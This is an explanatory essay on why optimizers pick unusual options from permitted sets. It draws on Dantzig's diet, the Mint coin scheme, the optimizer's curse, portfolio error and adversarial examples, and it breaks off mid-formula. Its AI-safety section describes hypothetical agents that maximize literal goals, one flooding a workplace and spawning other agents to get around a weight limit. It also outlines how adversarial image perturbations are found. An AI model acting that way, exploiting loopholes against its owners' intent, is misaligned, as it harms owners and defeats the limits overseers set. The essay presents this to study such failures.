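# Why optimizers choose unusual options from permitted sets, and what this means for allowlists

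## What is an allowlist, and what does its author take for granted?

An allowlist is a list of what a person or program may do, use or contact. Whoever enforces it refuses everything else by default. A company's register of approved suppliers is an allowlist, and so is the short list of numbers that a child's phone will dial. A denylist is a list of what is forbidden, and everything else is allowed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms describes an allowlist as a documented list of specific elements that policy allows, and it calls the opposite kind a blocklist. The older names were whitelist and blacklist.

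NIST's *Guide to Application Whitelisting* points out that antivirus software blocks activity known to be bad and permits all other activity, which makes it a denylist. The guide's example of an allowlist is a public kiosk that allows only a web browser and the machine's own security software to run.

An allowlist and a denylist can give identical results until a new option appears. CodePath's *Prefer whitelisting over blacklisting*, a guide for programmers, gives an example with six options, A to F, of which only the first three are acceptable. Forbidding D, E and F has the same effect as permitting only A, B and C. Then a dangerous new option, Z, appears unnoticed. The denylist lets Z through until somebody updates it, while the allowlist blocks Z from the start.

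### The case for refusing by default

The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the classic statement of the security argument in 1975, as one of eight principles for protecting information in computers. Under this principle, "fail-safe defaults", designers should base access on permission rather than exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

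They reasoned that the designers of any large system will fail to think properly about some of the objects they are protecting. If the author of an allowlist forgets an entry, the system refuses a legitimate user, who complains, and the author adds the entry. If the author of a denylist forgets one, the system allows access it should have blocked. Nobody has a reason to complain, so the hole can stay open through years of normal use.

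An allowlist can also take less work to write than a list of everything to block. Ranum's *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) compares the 30 or so legitimate programs on his own machine with the 75,000 viruses that a typical antivirus package then had to recognize. The numbers are two decades old, but the argument holds as long as good programs are fewer and change more slowly than bad ones.

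Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* that the principle of denying access by default rests on a tacit assumption that people use the system to get information. Someone who is refused a file still has whatever they had before, but someone who is refused control of a machine may be much worse off. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX tried to take control back from anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor readings, but the software kept control and the plane crashed. Refusing by default is therefore safe only when a refusal does no harm, which is usually true for files but not always for aircraft.

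Both the argument and Massacci's objection to it are about things the author left off the list, so neither applies to an entry that the author included without thinking it through. Least privilege, another of the 1975 principles, comes closer to addressing such entries. Under this principle, designers should give each user and program only the permissions that the job requires. Following it makes the list shorter but doesn't show the author what the remaining entries allow.

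One allowlist entry usually permits many different choices. The permitted set is every concrete choice that an allowlist lets through, including every setting, quantity and argument of each listed item. (An argument here is a value given to a command, such as the address in an instruction to send an email.) This set is usually too large for anyone to read through, even when the list takes only a few minutes. The kiosk's list has one entry of interest, the browser, but its permitted set includes every page a visitor can open and everything a visitor can type into a form. In a less obvious case from NIST's guide, some organizations approve software by publisher, on the assumption that everything from a trusted publisher deserves trust. Such an entry also admits the publisher's old versions, including those with known security holes.

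### Dantzig's diet

An early, well-documented search through such a set looked for the cheapest adequate diet. In 1945 the economist George Stigler asked which combination of 77 common foods would meet nine nutritional requirements at the lowest cost. His problem became one of the first tests of the simplex method, which the American mathematician George Dantzig devised in 1947 to solve linear programs. Solving a linear program means finding the quantities that make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible while satisfying a set of linear inequalities. Nine clerks with desk calculators needed about 120 man-days to find the answer, $39.69 a year, which was 24 cents less than Stigler's own estimate. Stigler had noted that nobody recommended eating this way. Professional dieticians' low-cost diets were two or three times as expensive because dieticians also considered taste, variety and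 custom, which his calculation left out.

A few years later Dantzig tried the method on himself. He told the story in *The Diet Problem* (1990), an essay that the economics blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. In the early 1950s he had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor had advised him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer choose his meals. He had data on more than 500 foods punched onto cards and set a limit of 1,500 calories a day. He reasoned that the trouble with diets is hunger, so he wanted the menu that would make him feel fullest. He measured fullness as the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it.

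In symbols, if *x* is the amount of a given food, and *w*, *h* and *c* are the weight, water and calories in one unit of it, the problem was roughly this:

- maximize the sum of (*w* − *h*)·*x* over all foods,
- keep the sum of *c*·*x* at or below 1,500,
- meet the minimum requirement for each nutrient,
- let no *x* fall below zero.

Only the calorie total limits the amount of any single food here, so it allows a large amount of a food with few calories and an unlimited amount of a food listed with none.

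Dantzig's wife, Anne, had agreed to cook whatever came out. The first evening's menu struck her as a bit weird but conceivable, until he read out the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. This was a data error. The source of the food data treated vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so under Dantzig's score every ounce counted as filling. He decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list. (His memory of the amount varied. In an interview on the website of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, INFORMS's *George Dantzig*, he recalled "a couple of gallons". The smaller figure is easier to believe, since 500 gallons fit under the calorie limit only if the data gave vinegar three calories a gallon or less.)

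The next day's solution included 200 bouillon cubes, and this time Dantzig found no mistake in the data. He stirred four cubes into a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out because it was pure brine. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no maximum for salt. The doctor replied that they didn't need one because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The requirements were meant for people, who would avoid this harm without a written rule. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day and later described this as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

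The next day's menu included two pounds of bran. Bran is wholesome in ordinary amounts, so there was no reason to remove it from the list; it only needed an upper bound. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital after eating that much, and offered a couple of cupfuls instead. He added the bound and ran the program again. The new menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead of the bran. The two foods apparently had similar nutritional contents, so limiting one led the program to choose the other. Writers on AI safety call this pattern the nearest unblocked strategy.

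At that point Anne had had enough. She told her husband that she had studied the menus and found some good ideas in them, and that she was putting him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds. The computer's suggestions were evidently useful to a cook who could immediately see which parts to ignore.

### What the author pictured

Vinegar, bouillon, bran and molasses were all on Dantzig's list of foods, and each menu satisfied every inequality he had written. But the list also allowed meals unlike the ones he had pictured when he drew it up.

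An optimizer is any process that compares options by a score and picks one that scores high. The IBM 701 running the simplex method was an optimizer, and so is a shopper who checks every price in the aisle. Often the score is a proxy, a stand-in for what the chooser's principal (the person the choice is made for) actually wants. Dantzig used dry weight as a proxy for feeling full. An office buyer who compares printer paper by price per sheet is also using a proxy if the office wants cheap paper that doesn't jam.

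The reference distribution is how likely each permitted option would be if people chose the way the list's author imagined. For bouillon, nearly all the probability is on zero, one or two cubes a day, and almost none is on 200. A strange option is a permitted option that is rare under this distribution, whether it is good or bad.

In June 2008 the US Mint began selling dollar coins directly to the public, with free shipping and payment by credit card, in the hope that people would spend them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Mint blocks frequent fliers’ scheme to collect easy miles*, a customer could buy up to 500 of each of five presidential coins, but the Mint set no limit on a sixth coin, which bore the image of Sacagawea. Some frequent fliers found an unusual option that these terms allowed. They bought coins by the thousand on cards that earned airline miles, deposited them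 at the bank, used the money to pay off the card and kept the miles.

The Mint believed that fewer than 1% of about 40,000 orders were of this kind. But WYSO's *How Frequent Fliers Exploit a Government Program to Get Free Trips* (2011) reports that the top 20 customers each bought between $219,000 and $696,000 worth of coins, or at least $4.4 million in total. A few people who search for the best deal can account for a large share of what an allowlist lets through, even when nearly everyone else uses it as its author expected.

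When the Mint wrote to its biggest buyers, it learned that some owned coin-operated laundromats and needed the coins for their machines. Their orders were as unusual as the frequent fliers', but they put the coins to use. An unusual choice can also leave everyone satisfied. In 1999 the food brand Healthy Choice offered airline miles for bar codes from any of its products. David Phillips, a Californian engineer, noticed the offer on a frozen entree that cost about $2, then found the brand's chocolate pudding at 25 cents a cup. According to Snopes' *Man Gets Millions of Air Travel Miles from Pudding Cups* (2000), he bought 12,150 cups, gave nearly all of them to charities that tore off the bar codes for him, and collected 1,253,000 miles. The company honored the offer, and one of its officials said the promotion had "met and exceeded expectations".

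Strange options are choices that the list permits but its author did not foresee. The Mint's spokesman said of the coin purchases, "It's not illegal," while insisting that they were an abuse of the system. Violations are different, because they break a rule. Examples are a customer who pays for coins with a stolen card and a program that gains permissions nobody gave it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) included the second kind, "privilege escalation," among the risks it named when announcing joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). Better enforcement can stop a violation, but not the choice of 200 bouillon cubes, which the list already permits.

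### Two readings of "safe"

Someone who calls an allowlist safe may mean that every member of the permitted set is safe, or only that a typical member is, so that a choice drawn from the reference distribution will very probably do no harm. The difference rarely matters in everyday use, and it is easy to check only the weaker claim and then believe the stronger one.

Suppose a list permits 1,000 options and exactly one is harmful. Someone who picks at random, with equal chances, has a 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) risk of choosing the harmful one. That is good enough for many purposes, and we could fairly call the list safe in the typical sense. A maximizer is an optimizer that always takes the option with the highest score. If it chooses from the same list and the harmful option scores highest, the risk is 100%.

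Making the harmful option rarer does not reduce the risk from a maximizer. If one option in a million is harmful instead of one in 1,000, the random chooser's risk falls a thousandfold, but the maximizer's stays at 100% as long as the harmful option still scores highest. Over a hundred draws from the 1,000 options, a random chooser has about a 9.5% chance of picking the harmful one at least once, and it takes roughly 700 draws for that chance to reach 50%. The maximizer picks it the first time and every time after, until somebody changes the list or the score.

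Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) makes the same point with numbers drawn from a bell curve. A single random draw has less than one chance in ten thousand of landing more than four standard deviations above the average. Among a million draws, about 32 will land that high, so a search for the maximum is almost certain to pick one that does. Garrabrant adds that this does not require an adversary. Any optimization makes rare outcomes likely when they also score well.

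Spot checks can therefore easily miss the harmful option. A reviewer who examines 20 of the 1,000 options at random has a 2% chance of seeing it, and one who examines 500 has a 50% chance. A clean result is decent evidence that typical options are safe, but poor evidence about the one a maximizer will choose.

The result in the example depends on the harmful option scoring highest. If harm and score are unrelated, the maximizer has the same 0.1% chance as the random chooser of picking the harmful option. If harmful options reliably score badly, the maximizer is safer than the random chooser. Dantzig's doctor could rely on typical behavior because his patients did not choose their food by dry weight per calorie. Dantzig did, and by that measure the saltiest item in the kitchen was one of the best options.

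## Why does the top-scoring option tend to be an unusual one?

Dantzig's diet went wrong in ways specific to vinegar and bouillon, but two general mechanisms, one statistical and one geometric, make results like his likely. First, scores are usually estimates, and an option can rank first because its score was overestimated. This happens most easily with options that people know little about. Second, even when every number is exact, for many kinds of score the best point in a permitted set lies at its edge, where some quantities are as large as the rules allow and others are zero.

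### Selection on error

Suppose a buyer compares several options. Each has a true value *μ*, which the buyer can't see, and an estimated value *V* = *μ* + *ε*, where *ε* is the error. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that each error averages zero. The buyer picks the option with the highest estimate, and three facts follow:

- The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, because otherwise the buyer would have picked that one.
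- The estimate for the truly best option is right on average, like every other estimate.
- The true value of the best option is at least as high as the true value of the winner.

On average, the top-scoring option's estimated value is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if estimation errors are ever large enough to change the ranking. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that picking the maximum is enough to produce it, even when the estimates are unbiased.

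The simplest case in "The Optimizer's Curse" has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates of those values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option is worth zero, so the chooser's "expected disappointment" is 0.85.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original article reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the article's simulation. With true values spaced one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations (originally reported as 0.22). With a spacing of two, it is still 0.21 (originally 0.05), even though the chooser finds the best option 92% of the time.

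More options make the problem worse. Whatever the true values are, the winner's error can't exceed the largest error in the set. For *n* normal errors with standard deviation *σ*, the largest averages at most *σ*√(2 ln *n*). For any positive *t*, the exponential of *t* times the largest error is at most the sum of the same exponential over all *n* errors, and each term in that sum averages exp(*t*²*σ*²/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (ln *n*)/*t* + *tσ*²/2. This bound is smallest at *t* = √(2 ln *n*)/*σ*, where it equals *σ*√(2 ln *n*).

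| Number of equally good options | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | Upper bound √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

Going from a thousand options to a million increases the overestimate by only about 50%. The overestimate can be much larger if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge mistakes are less rare. The middle column also assumes that errors are independent. A mistake that raises every estimate by the same amount doesn't affect the ranking, so selection doesn't make it any larger.

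The buyer may still have chosen well. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, points out that the "curse" is in what the buyer expects from the option. When all the errors are about the same size, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, but the buyer should expect less from it than the estimate suggests. The discussion under the post compares this with the winner's curse in bidding for contracts. If several contractors estimate the cost of the same job, the lowest bidder probably underestimated it and may lose money on the work.

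Even if every option's score is equally prone to error, the top scorer can be an unusual option simply because unusual options are more numerous. Suppose a list permits 1,000 options of equal merit, and its author pictured only 20 of them. Each option is equally likely to have the error that raises its score the most, so there is a 98% chance that the winner is one of the 980 the author didn't picture.

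### When some options are better understood than others

Estimation errors usually differ in size from option to option, and these differences matter more than the number of options. Suppose an evaluator ranks 30 charities by estimated lives saved per million dollars. The true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors have a standard deviation of 50 for the 15 well-measured charities and 200 for the 15 speculative ones. The two groups are equally effective on average. In 10,000 simulated runs, a speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually not the most effective of the 30.

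True differences and errors both add to the standard deviation of the estimates, which is √(100² + 50²), or about 112, for the well-measured group and √(100² + 200²), or about 224, for the speculative one. The highest of 15 normal draws averages 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, so the top well-measured charity has an estimate of about 194 lives, compared with 388 for the top speculative one. But true differences account for 80% of the variance in the first group and only 20% in the second, so the two charities really save about 155 and 78 lives on average. An evaluator who ignored the speculative charities would save nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the charity with the highest estimate.

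An allowlist usually contains the same mixture. An office may have checked its courier's price for a two-kilogram parcel against hundreds of invoices, while the price for a 900-kilogram crate comes from a formula that nobody there has tested. People have experience of the options they choose often, and little or none of the options that are rare under the reference distribution. The estimates are therefore roughest for the strange options, and a search for the highest estimate favors rough ones. (There are exceptions. Nobody needs a trial to know what 500 gallons of vinegar would do.)

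### Shrinking the estimates

The standard correction pulls each estimate toward a prior guess, and pulls less reliable estimates more strongly. Let *m* be the average true value of options of this kind, *τ* the standard deviation of their true values and *σ* the standard deviation of the errors. The correction changes an estimate *V* to *m* + *α*(*V* − *m*), where *α* is a number between zero and one.

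To find the best *α*, look at how far the adjusted estimate misses the truth. The miss has two parts. Shrinking hides some of the real difference between this option and the average, which contributes (1 − *α*)²*τ*² to the average squared miss. The share of the error that remains contributes *α*²*σ*². The total is smallest when (1 − *α*)*τ*² = *ασ*², which gives

*α* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²) = 1 / (1 + (*σ*/*τ*)²).

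The well-measured charities have a *σ*/*τ* of 0.5 and an *α* of 0.8, while the speculative ones have a *σ*/*τ* of 2 and an *α* of 0.2. With a prior guess of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a well-measured charity and 50 for a speculative one, so a speculative charity needs four times the raw score to match a well-measured one. After this adjustment, the simulated evaluator chose a well-measured charity 90% of the time. When it compared the top charity from each group, it picked the better one 75% of the time, up from about 30%.

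The adjustment also removes the disappointment. If the prior is right, the adjusted figure is the average true value of all options with that estimate, so choosing the option with the highest adjusted figure introduces no bias. Smith and Winkler call such methods "disciplined skepticism".

Unfortunately, the formula needs a separate value of *σ*, the size of the error, for each kind of option. Shrinking every estimate by the same factor toward the same prior makes the forecasts better calibrated but doesn't change the ranking, so the same strange option still ranks first. Changing the choice requires knowing which estimates are less reliable, so that those can be shrunk more.

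Evaluators usually learn the size of an error by comparing past estimates with what happened, as they can for couriers and parcels. They can't do this for an option that nobody has ever chosen, and if nobody has thought of the option, it is hard even to assign it to the right class. If an evaluator assumes that the speculative charities' errors have a standard deviation of 50 when it is actually 200, a speculative estimate of 400 lives shrinks to 320 instead of 80.

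People can still discount an option's score when they have a specific reason to doubt it. GiveWell, which ranks charities by cost-effectiveness, has multiplied the measured effect of deworming on incomes by 0.13 because the evidence came almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Someone had to examine deworming in particular to arrive at that number. Another partial remedy is to measure the winner again. The new measurement played no part in the selection, so it doesn't share the upward bias, but this only helps if the option can be tried before committing to it.

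### Portfolios from an approved list

Investment offers a long-running test of this. A fund often has a list of approved assets, its managers choose how much of each to hold, and later returns show how good the choice was. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the amounts by mean-variance optimization, which looks for the best trade-off between a portfolio's expected return and its variance, the usual measure of risk. To use the method, investors have to estimate each asset's expected return and variance, and the correlations between assets, usually from past prices.

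Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that the method's major problem is its tendency to maximize the effects of errors in these inputs. Without constraints, he wrote, it can do worse than putting the same amount into every asset.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give a small example. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility (the standard deviation of the return) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. They are interchangeable, so the best portfolio is half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimizer recommends holding 635% of the investor's wealth in the first asset and −535% in the second. (A negative holding is a short sale, in which the investor borrows an asset and sells it, hoping to buy it back for less.) Because the two assets move almost in step, betting on one against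 the other seems nearly free of risk, so the optimizer recommends a very large bet on a one-point difference in estimated return.

Based on the mistaken figures, this portfolio should return about 14% a year. It actually returns 8%, the same as the half-and-half portfolio, but with a volatility of about 26% instead of 20%. The portfolio is permitted if the fund allows short sales, but a person listing two similar assets probably wouldn't expect it.

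The financial analyst Mark Kritzman has long disputed that such examples matter much in practice. *Error Maximization*, a chapter in an asset allocation guide he co-wrote, concedes that optimization puts too much into assets with overestimated returns, and that adding more assets usually makes this worse. But it argues that even large mistakes in the amounts invested need not hurt performance much. If two assets are similar, errors in their estimated returns can greatly change how much goes into each, but one mixture performs much like another. If the assets are very different, small errors don't change the amounts much.

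Michaud (2019), in a comment on Kritzman, replied by testing Kritzman's own examples. He treated Kritzman's figures as the truth, simulated 60 months of returns from them, optimized on the simulated data and scored the result against the true figures. For a portfolio of eight countries' stock indexes, he reported the following values of a utility score that rewards return and penalizes risk:

| | Low aversion to risk | Medium | High |
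|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized with the true figures | 4.6 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Equal amounts of everything | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| Optimized with estimates (average) | 3.4 | 1.3 | −2.0 |

Equal-weight portfolios came close to the true optimum, as Kritzman's argument would suggest for similar assets, but the portfolios chosen with estimates did clearly worse. In Kritzman's other example, with four very different assets, the two kinds of portfolio performed about equally well. Michaud has a commercial interest here, as chief executive of the investment firm New Frontier Advisors, and his comment cites "Michaud optimization" as an example of the refinements that the standard method needs. His test is easy to repeat, though, and independent work supports its general result.

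The best-known such work, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009), compares 14 optimizing models with equal weighting on seven sets of market data, judging each portfolio by returns that came after the estimation period. Several of the models correct for estimation error, for example through Bayesian shrinkage, but none of the 14 was consistently better than equal weighting. The paper calculates that the basic method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

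Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, answered that poor estimates are to blame. Averages over a few recent years often imply implausible expected returns. When they used longer histories or simple, plausible assumptions instead, the optimized portfolios beat equally weighted ones. A simulation by Cornuéjols, Elçi and Köppe (2022), in *Portfolio optimization in the presence of estimation errors*, fits this explanation. Optimizing did worse than equal weighting when expected returns were estimated from a single observation, but improved greatly with 24 observations. Critics and defenders of optimization differ more in emphasis than in substance, since both accept that a strong search using poor estimates can do worse than no search.

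Optimizers have done somewhat better on more recent data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023. No strategy won on every dataset and measure, but strategies significantly beat equal weighting in 19 cases by the Sharpe ratio (return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility), compared with five in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti think the greater volatility of recent markets explains the change.

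Their results also show how unusual an unconstrained choice can be. On a dataset of international stock indexes, the basic mean-variance strategy traded an average of 787 times the portfolio's value each month, while equal weighting traded about 2% of it. When short sales were forbidden, the same strategy traded about 10% a month, and its Sharpe ratio rose from 0.04 to 0.13, compared with 0.09 for equal weighting.

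Forbidding short sales can improve the portfolio an optimizer chooses, even though the truly best portfolio may well include them. Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma explained why in a 2003 article subtitled "Why Imposing the Wrong Constraints Helps." They studied the portfolio with the lowest estimated variance. To find it, an optimizer sells an asset short when the asset's estimated covariances with the others are high (covariance measures how strongly two returns move together), but some of those estimates are high only by chance.

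A ban on short sales has the same effect as lowering the suspicious estimates. For each asset *i*, let *λᵢ* measure how strongly the ban constrains it, with zero for assets the ban doesn't affect. Jagannathan and Ma proved that an optimizer under the ban chooses exactly the portfolio that an unconstrained optimizer would choose with *sᵢⱼ* − *λᵢ* − *λⱼ* in place of each estimated covariance *sᵢⱼ*. A cap on holdings instead raises the covariances of assets that looked too good. A later note by Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang restates this result while correcting the proof of a different one. A crude limit can therefore provide some of the benefit of shrinkage without anyone having to know how large the errors are.

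The limit also throws away good options, so it helps only when it removes more error than value. On the largest dataset in Gelmini and Uberti's study, with 24 assets, forbidding short sales cut the optimizer's Sharpe ratio from 0.42 to 0.22. (On their other main measure, which subtracts a penalty for variance, the ban helped there too.)

Shortening the list can have a similar benefit, even when it has no bad entries, because there may be too little evidence to choose well from a long list. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) explains that in theory an investor can only gain from having more assets to choose from, but each added asset brings more quantities to estimate. For several common strategies, it finds that the best number of assets is slightly below half the number of months of data, or a little under 60 for an investor with ten years of monthly returns.

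However, *Extreme mean-variance solutions* (2009) attributes extreme portfolios to the way investors set up the problem, often with no rule except that the amounts must add up to the budget, so estimation error may not be the main cause. A search with so few limits has a lot of room to go to extremes, even if the inputs are perfect.

### Corners

Suppose an investor knows every asset's true expected return, cares about nothing else, and can't sell short or borrow. As Cornuéjols and colleagues note, the solution is trivial: put everything into the asset with the highest return. This portfolio is as concentrated as the rules allow, even though there is no estimation error.

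This is an instance of a general theorem that a linear score over a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner. A score is linear if it is a weighted sum of the quantities chosen, like a shopping bill. A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube, and linear rules like "at most 1,500 calories" and "no less than zero" define regions of this kind. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and its linear score is the same weighted average of the corners' scores. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so no point can beat the best corner, though other points can tie with it if the score is constant along an edge or a side.

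A corner is unusual because many limits hold exactly there at once: at least *n* of them when there are *n* quantities to choose. Stigler's diet problem has 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements. At most nine of the limits that hold exactly at a corner can be nutritional, so at least 68 foods must be at their lower limit of zero. The method therefore returns a diet of at most nine foods, whatever the prices are.

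The contrast with ordinary choices grows with the number of settings. Suppose a tool has 20 settings, each adjustable from 0 to 1, so that the permitted set is a 20-dimensional cube. The person who chose these ranges probably pictures moderate values. The region where every setting is between 0.1 and 0.9 makes up 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, of the cube's volume. In the other 98.8%, at least one setting is within 0.1 of its limit. With a single setting, only 20% of the range is that close to a limit.

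So most of this permitted set is already somewhat unusual, even before optimization. Each setting of a random point has a one-in-five chance of being within 0.1 of a limit, so on average four of the 20 are. A linear score always has a maximum at a corner, where all 20 settings are at their limits. The chance that a random point has all 20 within 0.1 of a limit is 0.2²⁰, or about one in a hundred trillion.

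If the score is linear and one corner is the only best solution, adding a limit that forbids that corner moves the best solution exactly onto the new limit rather than back to the middle. From any allowed point strictly inside the limit, a small step toward the old solution would still obey every rule and would raise the score, so that point can't be the best. This is one reason the nearest unblocked strategy often resembles the forbidden one so closely.

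### What the score leaves out

An extreme option does no harm if the score includes everything that matters, but scores usually leave something out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short contribution to the website Edge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if a system optimizes a function of *n* variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

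An optimizer often pushes a variable that the score omits to an extreme, because it does so whenever sacrificing that variable raises the score, even slightly. Suppose a dispatcher scores a driver's schedule only by the number of parcels delivered, and the driver has 12 hours to divide between driving and rest. If each hour of driving delivers ten parcels, each hour of rest lowers the score by ten, so the best schedule has no rest. The same would be true if an hour of rest lowered the score by only one parcel. If rest made no difference to deliveries, every amount of rest would score the same, and the schedule might include any amount. Even then, rest could end up at a limit, because some methods, including the simplex method, return only corners of the permitted set.

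Writers on AI safety call the resulting pattern edge instantiation. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, defines it as a problem for advanced AI systems in which most goals that people might try to write down or teach have their maximum at what looks to us like a weird extreme. Its main example is researcher Bill Hibbard's early proposal to train AIs to make humans smile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another researcher, objected that the highest-scoring outcome would be to fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. The score depends on the number of smiles and not on their size, so it is highest when the faces are as small as possible and the most of them fit.

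The entry distinguishes this from ordinary ambiguity. A system given a vague instruction might pick any outcome that fits it and will sometimes produce a surprising one, but a maximizer produces surprising outcomes systematically.

In another of its examples, an owner tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, expecting it to add about four buckets of water. If the agent's score rises with the amount of water, it floods the workplace. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses that allowance to build other agents, which flood the workplace again. A goal of "enough" water doesn't automatically prevent this either.

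Arbital also argues that good behavior in early tests may not last. A weak system built to produce smiles may find only ordinary ways to do so, such as making people happy, and its owners will conclude that the goal is sound. A more capable search over a larger set of options can find extreme options that the weak system missed. Replacing the optimizer can therefore change which entries on an allowlist are risky, even if nobody edits the list.

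These are thought experiments, and Arbital presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced systems. The argument also assumes that human values are too complicated for anyone to write down in full. If a score captured everything people care about, they would welcome its top-scoring option even if it looked odd. The corner theorem proves the general tendency for linear scores, but it can't show how often real goals behave like linear ones.

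### Where the geometry gives ordinary answers

Many scores peak in the interior of the permitted set. People give low ratings for taste to very weak and very strong coffee, so the highest-rated cup is somewhere in between. Diminishing returns have a similar effect. Suppose a manager divides one unit of money between two projects, and each returns the square root of what it receives. Giving everything to one project returns 1, while an even split returns about 1.41. Markowitz's method also moves away from the corners, because it penalizes risk and a mixture of assets usually carries less risk than a single one. With correct inputs, it puts half the money in each of the two interchangeable assets.

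An interior peak prevents extreme values only in the variables that the score includes. The ratings keep the coffee from becoming too strong but place no limit on the price of the beans. The peak also has to be in the right place. In the example with the 635% holding, the score had a peak, but an error of one percentage point moved it far beyond what a normal investor would consider.

The geometric argument also does not apply to short lists of fully specified items. If a canteen offers three fixed meals, the permitted set is three points, with no quantities to push to a limit and no options in between that the canteen could have overlooked. Selection on error still occurs. If the three meals are equally good, a customer who orders the one with the best estimate will overestimate it by 0.85 standard deviations on average, but the meal will still be one that the canteen planned. If customers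 can also enter the number of portions or a delivery address, they can place orders that the canteen did not plan for.

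## What do adversarial examples show about sets whose members are nearly all harmless?

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for image-recognition programs, consists of 150,528 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. When a classifier (a program that assigns labels to its inputs) labels one such image correctly, it also gives the right label to nearly all the images that differ from it by at most a small amount *ε* in each number. If *ε* is small enough, people can't tell these images apart, so they should all get the same label. An adversarial example is an image that someone has found by searching, which is almost identical to a correctly labeled one but gets the wrong label.

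The images within *ε* of the original form a permitted set defined by a very short rule. Researchers can both sample this set at random and search it for its worst member, which makes it useful for measuring how much the two results differ.

### Many small changes that add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a simple classifier whose score is a weighted sum of its *n* inputs. Changing input *i* by *ηᵢ* changes the score by *wᵢηᵢ*, where *wᵢ* is that input's weight. An attacker who can change each input by at most *ε* raises the score most by adding *ε* where the weight is positive and subtracting *ε* where it is negative. If every weight has the same size *m*, each input contributes *εm* and the score rises by *εmn*.

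Now suppose a coin flip decides whether to add or subtract *ε* at each input. Most of the contributions cancel. Their average is zero and each has a variance of *ε*²*m*², so the total has a standard deviation of *εm*√*n*. The chosen change therefore moves the score √*n* times as far as a typical random change of the same size. For the 150,528 numbers in the photograph, that is about 388 times as far. (If the weights vary in size, the ratio is lower. For weights drawn from a bell curve centered on zero, it is about 310.)

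Sampling more images hardly helps. A standard bound on sums of coin flips puts the chance that a random change moves the score even a tenth as far as the attacker's change below 1 in 10³²⁶. Both changes push every input to its limit, so both are corners of the permitted set, but most corners are harmless and the attacker needs a particular one.

Real image classifiers are neural networks, which are more complicated than weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues treated them as weighted sums. They calculated whether raising each pixel's brightness would increase or decrease the network's error, then moved every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increased it. They tested this on handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1 and an *ε* of 0.25, which leaves the digits readable. A type of network that got about 1% of ordinary digits wrong misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits,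 with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They also tested whether training on random members of the set protects a network against adversarial examples. A network trained on digits with *ε* randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial examples. One trained with random changes of any size up to *ε* misclassified 90.4%, no better than without the extra training. Training on adversarially chosen changes reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

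The weighted-sum explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an ordinary image to its adversarial version crosses many regions where the network follows different linear formulas, and that it crosses more of them than a path in a random direction does. The factor of √*n* is therefore exact for equally weighted sums but only suggestive for deep networks. The failure of training on noise is an experimental result that doesn't depend on this explanation, and it is direct evidence that spot checks inside a permitted set are a poor guide to the member a search will find.

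### Training for the worst permitted case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal numbers, *θ*, to make its average error small. If *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *L* a measure of error called the loss, the aim is

min over *θ* of E[ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) ],

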